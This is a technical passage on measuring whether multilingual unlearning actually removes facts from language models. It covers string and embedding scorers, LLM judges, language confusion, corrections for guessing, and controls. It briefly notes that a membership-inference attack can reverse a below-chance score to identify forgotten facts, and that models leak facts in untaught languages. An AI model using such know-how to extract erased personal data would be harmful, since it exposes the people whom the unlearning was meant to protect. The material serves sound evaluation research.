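Answer likelihood has the same problem, because it measures the probability of one fixed spelling. If unlearning makes the model switch from "Mammadov" to "Mamedov", the likelihood of the reference answer falls even though the model still names the right author.

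### Getting different spellings to match

A tester can add remedies one at a time, starting with the easiest, Unicode normalization. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows two encodings of some letters. The Russian "й", for example, can be one character or an "и" followed by a separate mark. Normalization converts both to the same form, and a stricter variant called NFKC also turns the full-width Latin letters common in Japanese text into ordinary ones.

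Normalization doesn't merge letters that only look alike, so a name that mixes a Cyrillic "а" with Latin letters fails to match the all-Latin spelling, even though the two look identical. It also keeps "ə" separate from "a". Some programs also delete accents, which is fairly safe in French, but in Hindi it would delete several vowel signs that Unicode classes as marks.

Digits and dates need their own rules. Suppose the answer is the author's birth date, October 12, 1987. A Hindi reply may give the year as "१९८७", which normalization leaves unchanged, so the program has to convert each digit by its numerical value. A Thai reply may give the year as 2530, counting from the Buddhist era, and a Japanese one as Shōwa 62. Converting every date to the form 1987-10-12 resolves most of these differences, but "12/10/1987" could mean either October 12 or December 10. Asking for the month in words avoids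 this ambiguity.

Russian case endings change the form of a name, so the author may appear as "Эльвина Мамедова" or "Эльвином Мамедовым". A lemmatizer, a program that reduces words to their dictionary form, can undo these endings, although it works less reliably on rare surnames. Stripping the ending can also erase the difference between the author and his sister, because "Мамедова" is both an inflected form of the man's surname and the basic form of the woman's.

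An alias list stores all accepted spellings of an answer. It is the most transparent remedy because anyone can read the list and object to an entry. But no list covers every spelling a model may produce, and the way a tester builds it can favor one model. If the aliases come from the original model's replies, the list misses new spellings from the unlearned model, which makes R too small. It is fairer to pool the unmatched replies of all three models and have a reader accept or reject each spelling without knowing which model wrote it.

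The list matters more when the model did not learn the fact in the language being tested. Shao and colleagues taught their facts in all ten languages, so their model had seen the key's exact spelling in each. In the Tensor's single-language runs, a model that learned a name in English had to work out the Russian spelling itself, so a strict comparison with one key would miss more correct answers.

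### Transliteration and translation

A program can also convert every answer into Latin letters and allow small differences. The usual measure of difference is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into the other. "Эльвин Мамедов" becomes "El'vin Mamedov" in many romanization schemes, with an apostrophe for the soft sign. Without the apostrophe and capitals, its distance from "elvin mammadov" is 2, because one "m" is missing and an "e" replaces an "a". Dividing 2 by the 14 characters of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 0.86.

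"Elvin Ahmadov" also has a distance of 2 and a similarity of 0.86, although Ahmadov is a different surname. "Elvin Mammadova" is closer to the key, with a distance of 1. No threshold accepts the Russian spelling and rejects these two. Edit distance is therefore better for selecting answers for human review than for deciding whether they are right.

The method also works less well the further a script is from an alphabet with written vowels. Arabic usually omits short vowels and has no standard letter for "v", so one possible spelling of the surname, "ممدوف", becomes "mmdwf" when converted letter by letter. Chinese breaks foreign names into syllables, so a surname written "马马多夫" becomes "mamaduofu". Comparing only the consonants helps with Arabic, but it makes more names look alike.

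Transliteration doesn't help match ordinary words across languages. If the answer is "wolves" and the model writes "lobos", the two don't match even though both are in Latin letters. The program has to translate such answers into the language of the key or look them up in a multilingual alias list. A translation model may return "a wolf" instead of "wolves", and it may also replace a misspelled name with a better-known one, so it should be given only the reply and never the answer key. Transliteration and aliases are safer for names, because a translator has no principled way to choose between "Mamedov" and "Mammadov".

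### Exact match, ROUGE-L and chrF++

After these conversions, a scorer compares the reply with the key. *Exact match* gives 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. It almost never accepts a wrong answer, but if the key is "Elvin Mammadov", it rejects "The author is Elvin Mammadov" because of the extra words. Checking whether the reply contains the key fixes that, but also accepts "not Elvin Mammadov".

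*ROUGE-L* finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the reply and the key, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the reply has m and the key has n, then precision is L/m, recall is L/n, and the score is 2L/(m + n). *chrF++* compares runs of one to six characters as well as single words and word pairs, and gives recall more weight than precision. Because it compares characters, it can partly match a word with a different ending, which ROUGE-L counts as a different word.

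The table applies both to six replies, with "Elvin Mammadov" as the key. The exact match, ROUGE-L and chrF++ values are calculated, while the entries for embedding similarity and the judge are what we would expect. chrF++ scores range from 0 to 100.

| Reply | Exact match | ROUGE-L | chrF++ | Embedding similarity | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elvin Mammadov | 1 | 1.00 | 100 | 1 | Correct |
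| The author is Elvin Mammadov | 0 | 0.57 | 80 | High | Correct |
| Elvin Mamedov | 0 | 0.50 | 52 | High | Correct |
| Эльвин Мамедов | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | Fairly high | Correct |
| Mammadov | 0 | 0.67 | 56 | Fairly high | Partly correct |
| Rashad Mammadov | 0 | 0.50 | 44 | Fairly high | Wrong |

ROUGE-L gives the same score to "Elvin Mamedov", a correct answer in Russian spelling, and "Rashad Mammadov", the wrong man with the right surname. The surname alone, which a model could guess, scores higher than either. chrF++ ranks "Elvin Mamedov" above "Rashad Mammadov", but by only 8 points, and it also scores the surname alone above both. The Cyrillic answer scores zero with all three string scorers until the program transliterates it.

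Scoring software can add its own errors. Google's rouge-score package for Python, which many evaluation tools use, by default converts text to lowercase and replaces everything except the letters a to z and the digits 0 to 9 with spaces. A reply in Cyrillic or Devanagari then has no words left and scores 0 even against an identical key. "Məmmədov" is split into "m", "mm" and "dov". In a Russian sentence that contains a name in Latin letters, only the name remains. The package accepts a different word splitter, but the tester has to supply one. Because package versions and the tools built around them differ, every test should begin by scoring the answer key against itself in each language, since any score below 1 reveals a software fault.

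Even when ROUGE-L works, its scores depend on how a language separates words. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) seven facts about each of 40 invented people in English, German, Chinese, Korean and Russian, then unlearned some of them in English. On the German forget set, exact match was 0.57 and ROUGE-L was 0.91. If the exact matches scored 1, the other answers averaged (0.91 − 0.57) / 0.43 = 0.79. ChatGPT, acting as a judge, also found 0.57 of the German answers correct, so the other answers were evidently wrong despite their high scores. The answers are full sentences built from templates, so a reply with the wrong hobby or country still repeats most of the correct sentence.

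In Chinese, exact match and ROUGE-L were almost equal, at about 0.64. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that splits at spaces can treat a whole sentence as one word, and ROUGE-L then gives credit only for exact matches. This would explain why wrong answers got almost no ROUGE-L credit in Chinese but about 0.7 to 0.8 in the other languages. ROUGE-L was 0.64 in Chinese and 0.90 in Russian, so a tester who compared only those scores would conclude that the model had forgotten more in Chinese, although exact match was 0.64 in both.

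### The floor of embedding similarity

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Embedding similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the lists for the reply and the key. Unlike string comparison, a multilingual embedding model can give a correct answer a high score even when the answer and the key are in different scripts or languages.

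Similarity in meaning is a poor test of whether a model knows a fact, however, because a wrong answer of the right type is close in meaning to the right one. In CLLPU, Shao and colleagues used the embedding model BGE-M3 to measure the similarity between answers to paired questions, such as matching questions about Hurricane Helene and Hurricane Milton. The paired answers are factually different, but their average similarity was about 0.48 to 0.50. A model that always gave the answer for the wrong hurricane would therefore appear to have kept about half of the knowledge.

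The table compares three scorers on the facts the model should forget in every language. The questions for gradient ascent are in the language used for unlearning, and those for SimNPO are in the other languages. I calculated R from the published averages.

| Scorer | Original | Retain-only | Gradient ascent | R | SimNPO | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.700 | 0.074 | 0.007 | −0.11 | 0.065 | −0.01 |
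| ROUGE-L | 0.766 | 0.208 | 0.019 | −0.34 | 0.164 | −0.08 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.873 | 0.568 | 0.327 | −0.79 | 0.552 | −0.05 |

After gradient ascent, exact match was 0.007 and embedding similarity was 0.327. Shao and colleagues warn against interpreting the similarity score as a third of the knowledge remaining. The score is far below the floor for plausible wrong answers, so the model had probably stopped giving answers of the right kind. Exact match on the retained facts was also 0.007, which fits this explanation. SimNPO's similarity score was 0.552, but the retain-only model scored 0.568, so SimNPO's score doesn't indicate that much knowledge remained.

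Subtracting the retain-only score corrects much of the problem, but the scale for embedding similarity is still narrow. The original and retain-only models are 0.31 apart on embedding similarity and 0.63 apart on exact match, so an error of 0.03 in the unlearned model's score shifts R by 0.10 with embeddings and by 0.05 with exact match. The floor may also vary by language, but a tester can measure it in each one by scoring every key against the keys of a few similar questions. Names need particular caution, because "Rashad Mammadov" and "Elvin Mamedov" may be about equally close to the key.

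### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that checks whether a reply matches the answer key. It can recognize a Cyrillic name, a date in another calendar and a Spanish word for wolves without separate rules for each. In μ²-Bench, Hwang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to mark each reply yes or no, and they report the share marked yes.

Their results show that a judge and a likelihood score can differ widely. In one setting, Gemma3-12B unlearned 1 percent of the people with LingTea, the multilingual method of Choi and colleagues. The average likelihood of the correct answers in the teaching languages fell from nearly 1.00 to 0.45, but the judge still accepted 92 percent of the replies. In another setting, Qwen2.5-7B unlearned the same share with NPO. The likelihood fell to 0.39, and the judge accepted only 9 percent. Likelihood alone would have hidden this difference between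 the models, because a model can keep giving the right answer while the wording it is most likely to use moves away from the answer key.

Skow and colleagues use a more detailed procedure. Their judge, Qwen3.5-27B, receives the question, the answer key, the reply and the expected language. It splits the key into single facts and labels each one as fully, partly or not disclosed in the reply. *Full leakage* is the share of replies that disclose every fact fully, and *any disclosure* is the share that disclose at least one fact at least partly. Across different choices of source languages for unlearning, full leakage was 25 to 32 percent and any disclosure was 47 to 57 percent, so the choice of measure can roughly double the reported residual knowledge.

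To check the judge, a human rater assessed 192 facts from TOFU's forget set without knowing the judge's labels. Agreement between the rater and the judge appears below as a percentage and as Cohen's κ, which is (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a κ of 1 means it is perfect.

| Label | Agreement | κ (95% interval) | Judge's rate minus human's |
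|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact: none, partial or full | 81.8% | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.77) | – |
| Full leakage | 94.7% | 0.86 (0.69 to 0.98) | −4.1 points (−9.9 to +0.4) |
| Any disclosure | 88.6% | 0.77 (0.64 to 0.87) | −11.4 points (−17.9 to −6.2) |

The judge and the human rater disagreed about disclosure in 11.4 percent of cases, which equals the undercount. Unless the two figures use different weights, every disagreement was a disclosure that the rater saw and the judge missed. The judge was much better at recognizing complete answers than partial ones, so a tester who relies on it should trust the full-leakage figure more and treat the any-disclosure figure as a lower bound.

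The calibration has several limits. Only one human rated the replies, so nobody knows how often two humans would have agreed. Skow and colleagues drew half of the 120 replies from cases where Qwen3.5-27B and a second judge, GPT-5.4, gave different labels. These cases are harder than average, so the judge probably makes fewer errors on ordinary replies. All the replies came from Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model than the three in the main experiments.

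Skow and colleagues also don't name the languages of the sampled replies. One person can read only a few of the 174 language–script pairs, so the calibration is no evidence that the judge works in Hausa or Nepali. The leakage figures above come from Arabic, Chinese, English, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. In a separate set that includes low-resource languages, the original models gave full answers in Nepali only 72 to 78 percent of the time, the lowest rate among the set's six languages. The models may have learned less in Nepali, or the judge may have missed correct answers, and someone who reads Nepali would have to check the replies to tell which.

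This is why Shao and colleagues left judges out of CLLPU's main results. Strictness can vary by judge and by language, and this variation would mix with the differences between languages that the benchmark is supposed to measure. The concern is justified, but string scorers such as ROUGE-L have the same weakness, as the Chinese scores of Llama 2 suggest. Thai and Japanese, which CLLPU includes, don't put spaces between words either. A judge with a measured error rate in each language is better than a string scorer with an unknown one.

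### Answers in the wrong language

A model can also answer correctly but in a language the tester didn't request. Researchers call this *language confusion*, whether the whole answer is in the wrong language or the answer mixes languages. This is different from switching languages because the question asks for it.

In their 2025 study, Hwang and colleagues also taught facts about their invented people to Qwen2-7B, which is more strongly multilingual than Llama 2. After unlearning in English, Qwen2 answered most questions in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. The table shows the results for gradient difference. ChatGPT judged the replies and accepted a reply in any language if it contained the same information as the answer key.

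| Question in | Forget set: exact match | Forget set: judge | Retain set: exact match | Retain set: judge | N-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0 |
| English | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 100 |
| German | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 100 |
| Korean | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 96 |
| Russian | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 100 |

By exact match, the model had forgotten everything in the forget set in four of the five languages, but the judge marked half of the forget-set answers as correct, averaged over the languages. Exact match also fell to about zero on the retain set, although the model still answered correctly on about 90 percent of the retained facts. A tester who looked only at exact match might conclude that unlearning had destroyed the model.

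Guessing accounts for part of the judge's 0.50, since several attributes have only two or three possible values and blind guessing from the lists would get about 20 percent right. The forget-set scores are all multiples of 1/14, which suggests that the set has only 14 questions per language, about two people. The switch in language is beyond doubt, but the share of remaining knowledge is very uncertain.

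### Measuring language confusion

The last column of the table is the *N-Mix* score, which Hwang and colleagues introduced to measure the confusion. A language detector is unreliable on short or mixed text if it has to give one verdict for the whole reply. N-Mix therefore cuts the reply into overlapping fragments of n words and identifies the language of each:

N-Mix(n) = 100 × (fragments in a language other than the question's) / (all fragments)

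The final score is the average for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6. It is near 0 if the reply is in the same language as the question and near 100 if it is in a different one. Hwang and colleagues got such values when they paired the answer keys with questions in the same language and in different ones.

Qwen2 averaged 79.14 across the five languages, while Llama 2 averaged only 0.27. In a second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99 on English questions, which it tended to answer in Spanish. It scored only 9 on German questions and less than 1 on those in Hindi, Spanish and Thai.

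Hwang and colleagues suggest that the model satisfies the training objective in the easiest way. Gradient ascent makes the English answer less probable, and a model that has learned the same answer in Chinese can satisfy the objective by switching to Chinese. Two controls support this explanation. When they unlearned the facts in all five languages at once, the average N-Mix score fell to 0.40 for Qwen2 and 0.49 for Llama 3.1. When they taught and unlearned the facts only in English, Qwen2 scored 0.13.

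The explanation accounts for Spanish answers to English questions, but not for Qwen2's Chinese answers to Russian questions, since the training didn't directly make the Russian answers less probable. Qwen2 also answered the retained questions in Chinese, even though gradient difference rewards the model for answering them in English. The model may have learned a broad preference for Chinese instead of learning to avoid particular English words.

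Language confusion can also affect a single word. In an example from Hwang and colleagues' μ²-Bench, the key word of an English reply was "wolves" before unlearning. Afterward, the model's most probable next word at that point was "lobos", the Spanish for "wolves". The model still had the fact, even though the researchers hadn't used Spanish for teaching or unlearning in either of their setups. A model can therefore reveal a fact in a language in which it was never taught that fact.

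Most scorers handle this case badly. If only the last word of a ten-word reply has changed, from "wolves" to "lobos", ROUGE-L is 0.90, the same as if the model had written "bears". If the key is just "wolves", a reply of "lobos" scores 0. The change barely affects N-Mix either. Only one fragment of each length contains "lobos", so the score is at most about 16, and it is 0 if the detector labels each fragment by the majority of its words. A two-word name is too short to produce any fragments for N-Mix.

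In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) use two simpler measures on Korean text. The word precision rate is the share of words in the requested language, and the language precision rate is the share of sentences in which at least 90 percent of the words are in that language. They point out that such rules can't distinguish language confusion from legitimate foreign terms, and that LLM judges don't do this reliably either. A four-word Russian reply that gives "Elvin Mammadov" in Latin letters has a word precision rate of 0.5, although many Russian readers would accept it. An unlearning test should therefore not count names as foreign words.

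Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing words, can also cause language confusion. When Lee and colleagues tested OLMo2-7B without any unlearning, the share of sentences in Korean by the 90 percent rule fell from 94 percent at temperature 0.7 to 30 percent at 1.2. All three models in an unlearning test need the same temperature, preferably 0, because random word choices alone can change the language.

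The Tensor indicates how common the problem is under milder conditions. Its original models answered entirely in the requested language about 99 percent of the time. After unlearning in three of six languages, the judge flagged 6.5 to 13 percent of replies as being in the wrong language or mixing languages. The judge records this separately and counts any disclosed fact regardless of the language. Other tests should do the same, because answering in the wrong language does not protect a person whose name the model reveals.

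### When the scorer works better in one language

Suppose that after unlearning, a model still answers 20 percent of the questions correctly in both English and Hindi. The matching program recognizes 95 percent of correct English answers but only 60 percent of correct Hindi ones, because it misses many valid spellings. The measured accuracy is then 0.20 × 0.95 = 19 percent in English and 0.20 × 0.60 = 12 percent in Hindi. The model appears to have forgotten more in Hindi, although it has forgotten the same amount in both languages.

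If the original model answers every question correctly and the retain-only model answers none correctly, R is 0.20 in both English (19/95) and Hindi (12/60), as long as the program misses the same share of every model's correct answers within each language. That share may change after unlearning.

A fluent reader can measure the program's error rates directly. If it accepts a share s of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, the true share of correct answers is

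(reported share − f) / (s − f)

If the true rate in Hindi is 20 percent, with s = 0.60 and f = 0.05, a program would report 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 16 percent. The formula recovers the true rate, (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 20 percent. The reader has to estimate s and f separately for each model and language.

This correction needs a fair number of answers. If f is zero and the reader estimates s = 0.60 from 50 correct Hindi answers, the 95 percent interval for s is about 0.46 to 0.74. A reported 12 percent could then correspond to a true share of 16 to 26 percent, and this range doesn't include the uncertainty from the limited number of questions. With 200 correct answers, the range for the true share narrows to about 18 to 23 percent.

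For a forget set of 40 questions, grading the replies by hand is easier than correcting the matching program. Three models give 120 replies per route, which a fluent reader can grade in about an hour with the model names hidden. With 400 questions, the program can accept exact matches and known aliases, and the reader can check the rejected replies that contain a similar name, a word in another language or a partial answer. The reader can then check a random sample of the remaining rejections to estimate how many correct answers are still missed.

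## Telling recall from guessing where the model is weak

Suppose the unlearned model gets 34 of 100 Swahili multiple-choice questions about the forget set right after a fluent reader has corrected the scoring. The tester still has to find out where the right and wrong answers came from.

A wrong answer to a Swahili question can mean that unlearning removed the fact, that the model never knew it in Swahili, or that the model can't handle Swahili questions in this format. A right answer can come from recall, chance, or a guess based on a cue, such as a surname that suggests a country. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) similarly warns that a wrong choice on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge doesn't show whether a method removed the knowledge, changed the ranking of the options, or damaged the model's ability to write coherent text.

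| Answer | Possible cause | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The fact is gone | The original model answers correctly, and the unlearned model still answers retained facts in that language |
| Wrong | The model never had the fact in this language | The original model also fails, but succeeds when the prompt supplies the fact |
| Wrong | The model can't handle the question | The model fails even when the prompt supplies the fact |
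| Right | Recall | The unlearned model does better than the retain-only model |
| Right | Chance | The model picks a different answer when the options change places |
| Right | A cue | The model gives the same answer about an invented person with a similar name |

### Correcting for chance

Suppose the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, picking each of m options equally often. Its expected accuracy a is the share it knows plus the share it guesses correctly:

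a = k + (1 − k)/m

Subtracting 1/m from both sides gives a − 1/m = k(1 − 1/m), and therefore

k = (a − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

For an accuracy of 34 percent on questions with four options, k = (0.34 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.12. On this reading, the model recalled 12 of 100 answers and guessed correctly on 22 of the other 88.

With fewer questions, a model is more likely to score well above chance by luck. The accuracy of a model that only guesses has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / n), which is 2.2 percentage points for 400 questions and 4.3 for 100. An accuracy of 34 percent is therefore about 4.2 standard errors above chance with 400 questions, but only 2.1 with 100. A model that only guesses would get 34 or more out of 100 right about 3 percent of the time, which is often enough to cause false alarms when a test covers dozens of languages.

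The estimate of k is less certain. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.18 with 400 questions and from 0 to 0.24 with 100. These intervals are too narrow if there are several questions about each author.

k is also not a count of known facts. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question, but can't choose between the other two, scores 50 percent. The formula gives k = 0.33, although the model doesn't fully know a single answer.

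### When guesses are not uniform

The formula assumes that a model without the answer picks every option equally often. Suppose the model always picks A, and A happens to be correct for 34 of the 100 questions. The formula again gives k = 0.12, although none of the correct answers come from recall. Asking each question with the options in four orders, so that the right answer appears once in each position, lowers this model's accuracy to exactly 25 percent.

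The correction can go far wrong, as it does for Sun and colleagues' WHP+ model, which answered "Yes" to every statement about its targets. With two options, the formula gives k = 1 for the true statements and k = −1 for the false ones. Their average is 0, which equals the difference between the model's "Yes" rates on true and false statements. The average has to weight the two groups equally because this test had 23 true statements and 522 false ones.

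Refusals, by contrast, make k too low. On four-option questions, a model that knows 20 percent of the answers and refuses the other questions scores 20 percent, so the formula gives k = −0.07. Crediting each refusal with 1/m of a correct answer fixes this. The accuracy becomes 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40, and k is 0.20.

Entropy helps to distinguish guessing from a preference for one letter. It measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the m options, from 0 when one option gets all of it to ln m when all are equally likely (1.61 for five options). A model that always picks A with confidence would have chance accuracy but an entropy near 0. Sun and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.18 for the original model, 1.10 after WHP+, and 1.61 after DF-MCQ. The DF-MCQ model also had chance accuracy, which is consistent with guessing, but its training had directly rewarded an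 even spread.

### Guesses from names and other cues

A model can do better than chance without remembering anything. Sun and colleagues note that their DF-MCQ model's answers were close to random apart from some unavoidable prior expectations, such as those that arise because names can suggest nationalities. For models that complete factual sentences, *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) likewise separates exact recall from guesswork and from two heuristics, bias from a person's name and bias from the wording of the prompt.

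If cues raise the success rate of guesses from 1/m to g, the correction becomes

k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

An accuracy of 34 percent gives k = 0.12 when g = 0.25 but k = 0.06 when g = 0.30, so a small error in the guessing rate can double the estimate of k. The retain-only model's score is the best available estimate of g, because that model is given the same cues. If a tester uses this g for both the unlearned model and the original, the residual access R is the unlearned model's k divided by the original's.

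Swapping names is a more direct check for cues. The tester replaces "Elvin Mammadov" with several invented Azerbaijani names and asks the original model where each person was born. If it answers "Baku" 40 percent of the time, then a 40 percent success rate on birthplace questions about forget-set authors from Baku is not evidence of recall. The invented names should match the author's apparent gender and nationality, and the rest of the question should stay the same.

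The wrong options in a multiple-choice question matter for the same reason. If the choices are Baku, Lima, Oslo and Hanoi, a model that recognizes an Azerbaijani surname can answer correctly. Choosing among Baku, Ganja, Sumgait and Lankaran requires more than the surname, although a model may still favor Baku because it is the capital.

Names don't affect every question this much. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on facts they had to reach through a surrounding context. Replacing English names in English prompts with Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones typically changed accuracy by no more than about 1 percent. The context in those prompts led to the answer, so the name added little. Names matter more in questions about a person's birthplace, nationality or gender, so the tester should report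 the guessing rate for those questions separately.

The guessing rate also has to be measured in the language of the test. A Russian surname ending can reveal an author's gender, and a question written in Azerbaijani makes a place in Azerbaijan a more plausible answer. A guessing rate measured in English can therefore be too low for tests in either language.

### Scores below the floor

The *floor* is the score that a model without the facts gets. For the retain-only model of Shao and colleagues, the floor was 0.0735 by exact match and 0.208 by ROUGE-L. When a language model judged the answers, it was 0.167 in English and 0.130 on average in the other nine languages.

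Guessing can contribute to these scores, because many questions about recent hurricanes have the same few likely answers, such as a year or an American state, and ROUGE-L gives credit for single matching words. The base model may also know some details, even though every topic became news after its release. For example, one topic in the benchmark's other half is the opening ceremony of the 2024 Summer Olympics, whose organizers had announced the date and the setting on the Seine long before.

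A successfully unlearned model should still make these lucky guesses. If a model that was never trained on the facts gets 7 percent of them exactly right, an unlearned model that scores below 1 percent must be avoiding the right answers or failing to answer properly. The scores on retained facts show which is more likely. The table gives exact match in the language used for unlearning.

| Model | Facts to forget | Facts to retain |
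|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.700 | 0.701 |
| Retain-only | 0.074 | 0.701 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| NPO | 0.006 | 0.684 |

Gradient ascent and NPO have almost the same score on the facts to forget. For gradient ascent, the results on retained facts again suggest general damage. NPO left the retained answers nearly intact in this language, so suppression of particular answers better explains its score.

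Suppression can itself reveal what a model once learned. Shao and colleagues tested this with membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's probabilities whether a given text was in its training data. They compared facts from the forget set with held-out facts that were not in the training data. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen forget-set fact as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen held-out fact. The simplest attack, which uses the average log-probability of the answer, had an AUC of 0.97 on the original model and 0.46 on the retain-only model.

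After NPO the AUC was 0.20, so the held-out fact looked more familiar than the forgotten one in about 80 percent of pairs. Someone who knows this can reverse the ranking and pick out the forgotten facts fairly well. Shao and colleagues therefore warn against treating an AUC below 0.5 as stronger unlearning. Gradient ascent had a seemingly ideal AUC of 0.50, but the model could no longer answer questions about the retained facts either.

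### Languages in which the model never had the fact

Suppose the average likelihood of the correct Swahili answers is 0.08 for the original model, 0.05 for the retain-only model and 0.07 for the unlearned model. Then R = (0.07 − 0.05) / (0.08 − 0.05) = 0.67. Two thirds of the knowledge seems to remain, but the original gap was only 0.03, of which 0.02 is left.

Small errors in the three averages can change this result a lot. If each average has an independent standard error of 0.005, the standard error of R is about 0.21. With the gap of 0.35 from the earlier Russian example, the same errors would give R a standard error of only 0.02.

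Skow and colleagues' eligibility rule requires an original likelihood of at least 0.10 and a gap of at least 0.05. This Swahili route meets neither requirement. The rule removes the worst cases, but R is still imprecise for a route that barely qualifies. With a gap of 0.05 and the same errors, the standard error would be about 0.12.

By the criterion that measures gain over the base model, Tiny Aya had sufficient access on 65.3 percent of native routes in other languages, compared with 65.5 percent for Qwen3-4B and 29.6 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. Under the stricter rule, which uses the retain-only model, the Tiny Aya model that learned the facts in Armenian had no eligible native route in any other language. A tester who counted low scores as forgetting would conclude that unlearning in Armenian had completely succeeded in all the other languages.

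The tester should apply the eligibility rule to the original and retain-only models before looking at the unlearned model's answers. Otherwise the tester can easily find a reason to drop a language with inconvenient results. The report should list any route that fails the rule as "not measurable".

A separate language test can help explain why a route fails. Skow and colleagues used Belebele, a reading test in which the model gets a passage and a question with four options. The answer is in the passage, so the model doesn't need to remember it.

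| Belebele accuracy (%) | Tiny Aya Global | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.4 | 91.4 | 83.6 |
| Russian | 71.2 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Portuguese | 69.0 | 81.8 | 22.9 |
| Hausa | 50.1 | 28.1 | 30.1 |
| Somali | 30.3 | 29.9 | 25.2 |
| Nyanja | 29.0 | 29.7 | 25.6 |

Belebele has 900 questions per language. About 95 percent of the time, a model that guessed on all of them would score between about 22 and 28 percent, so Llama's results in Somali and Nyanja look like pure guessing. If Llama failed open-ended questions in Somali, that would be very weak evidence of unlearning.

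Llama's Portuguese result is also at chance, but it is probably misleading. Skow and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning in another language helped Llama answer native questions, and Portuguese was among its five best languages, with an average gain in answer likelihood of 0.17. A model that couldn't read Portuguese would be unlikely to improve that much, so the Belebele score may come from a problem with the prompt or the option letters. Failed controls should therefore be checked for such problems as carefully as failed probes.

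Teaching a model facts directly in a weak language can hide how poorly it understands that language. Qwen scored only 28.1 percent on the Belebele reading comprehension test in Hausa. But after fine-tuning on six languages, including Hausa, it gave full answers to at least 75 percent of the questions in each. It had learned to reproduce Hausa answers although it could barely understand a Hausa passage, so it may fail a reworded question only because it doesn't understand the new wording.

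Lizzo and Heck saw a similar risk in their results for Llama 2 and Mistral. Across English and Spanish, every unlearning method left forget quality poor while hardly changing the models' general usefulness. They concluded that the models lacked meaningful skill in Spanish and had overfitted to facts in a language they didn't know. Lizzo and Heck based further analysis on models with explicit multilingual training.

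The utility scores support this explanation for Llama 2, which had 0.05 in Spanish and 0.57 in English before unlearning. Mistral scored about 0.65 in both languages, so its Spanish results are harder to dismiss. Results from a test like Belebele, run before fine-tuning, would be a firmer basis for excluding a model than its description as monolingual.

### Positive controls

A *positive control* is a probe that the model should still be able to answer. If the model fails it in a given language, the test can't detect knowledge in that language, so a low forget-set score there isn't evidence of forgetting.

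Retained facts in the same language are the most useful control. In CLLPU, the original model scores 0.763 ROUGE-L on the retained facts. After NPO, the score is 0.739 in the language used for unlearning but only 0.391 in the others. The forget-set score in those other languages is 0.111, which would look like thorough forgetting without the control.

Exact match gives a rough idea of how much knowledge such a test would miss. After NPO, it fell from 0.701 to 0.283 on retained facts outside the source language, about 40 percent of its former value. If NPO had harmed the forgotten facts only through the same general damage, the model would correctly answer about 40 percent of questions on facts it still knew, so a single wrong answer would be weak evidence that a fact is gone.

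Averages can also hide languages where the control fails. In the language-conditioned part of the benchmark, Shao and colleagues applied NPO with Arabic as the source language. The retained facts scored 0.596 in Arabic but only 0.030 on average in the other nine languages. A tester could therefore learn almost nothing from a near-zero forget-set score in those nine languages.

The control facts have to be as familiar to the original model as the forgotten ones. CLLPU's matched pairs meet this condition, since the original model scores almost equally on the two sets. But because the pairs are so similar, unlearning facts about Hurricane Helene may also damage the model's knowledge of Hurricane Milton, even if the model can still answer other questions in that language. Adding retained facts about unrelated topics shows whether the damage is limited to similar topics.

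A general benchmark can't replace these controls. In the language-conditioned setting, gradient ascent lowered average Belebele accuracy only from 0.809 to 0.787, but it lowered ROUGE-L on the retained facts in the source language from 0.827 to 0.078. The models could still answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, but could hardly produce the facts they were supposed to keep.

### Supplying the fact or part of the answer

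Another control puts the fact in the prompt. The tester writes a short Swahili passage giving Elvin Mammadov's birthplace and date of birth, then asks in Swahili who was born in Baku on that date. A model that fails has trouble with the language, the question or the answer format. If the original model succeeds with the passage but fails without it, it can handle the question but can't recall the fact in Swahili.

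The passage should mention at least two authors with different birthplaces. With only one name in the prompt, the model could copy it without understanding the question. It also helps to put the right name first in half of the passages and second in the other half.

The same control should also be run on the unlearned model with passages about retained authors. If the model answers from those passages but refuses when a passage names Elvin Mammadov, unlearning has probably tied the refusal to his name, and the fact may still be in the model. A method that disturbs internal activations, such as RMU, could cause a similar failure without a refusal.

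A smaller hint can reveal facts that a model knows but fails to produce. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that giving the 8-billion-parameter Llama the first token of the answer raised its accuracy on TriviaQA, an ordinary question-answering test, from 77.0 to 89.2 percent. The gain was larger for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, from 40.2 to 68.1 percent, and smaller for the 70-billion-parameter one, from 90.9 to 94.9 percent.

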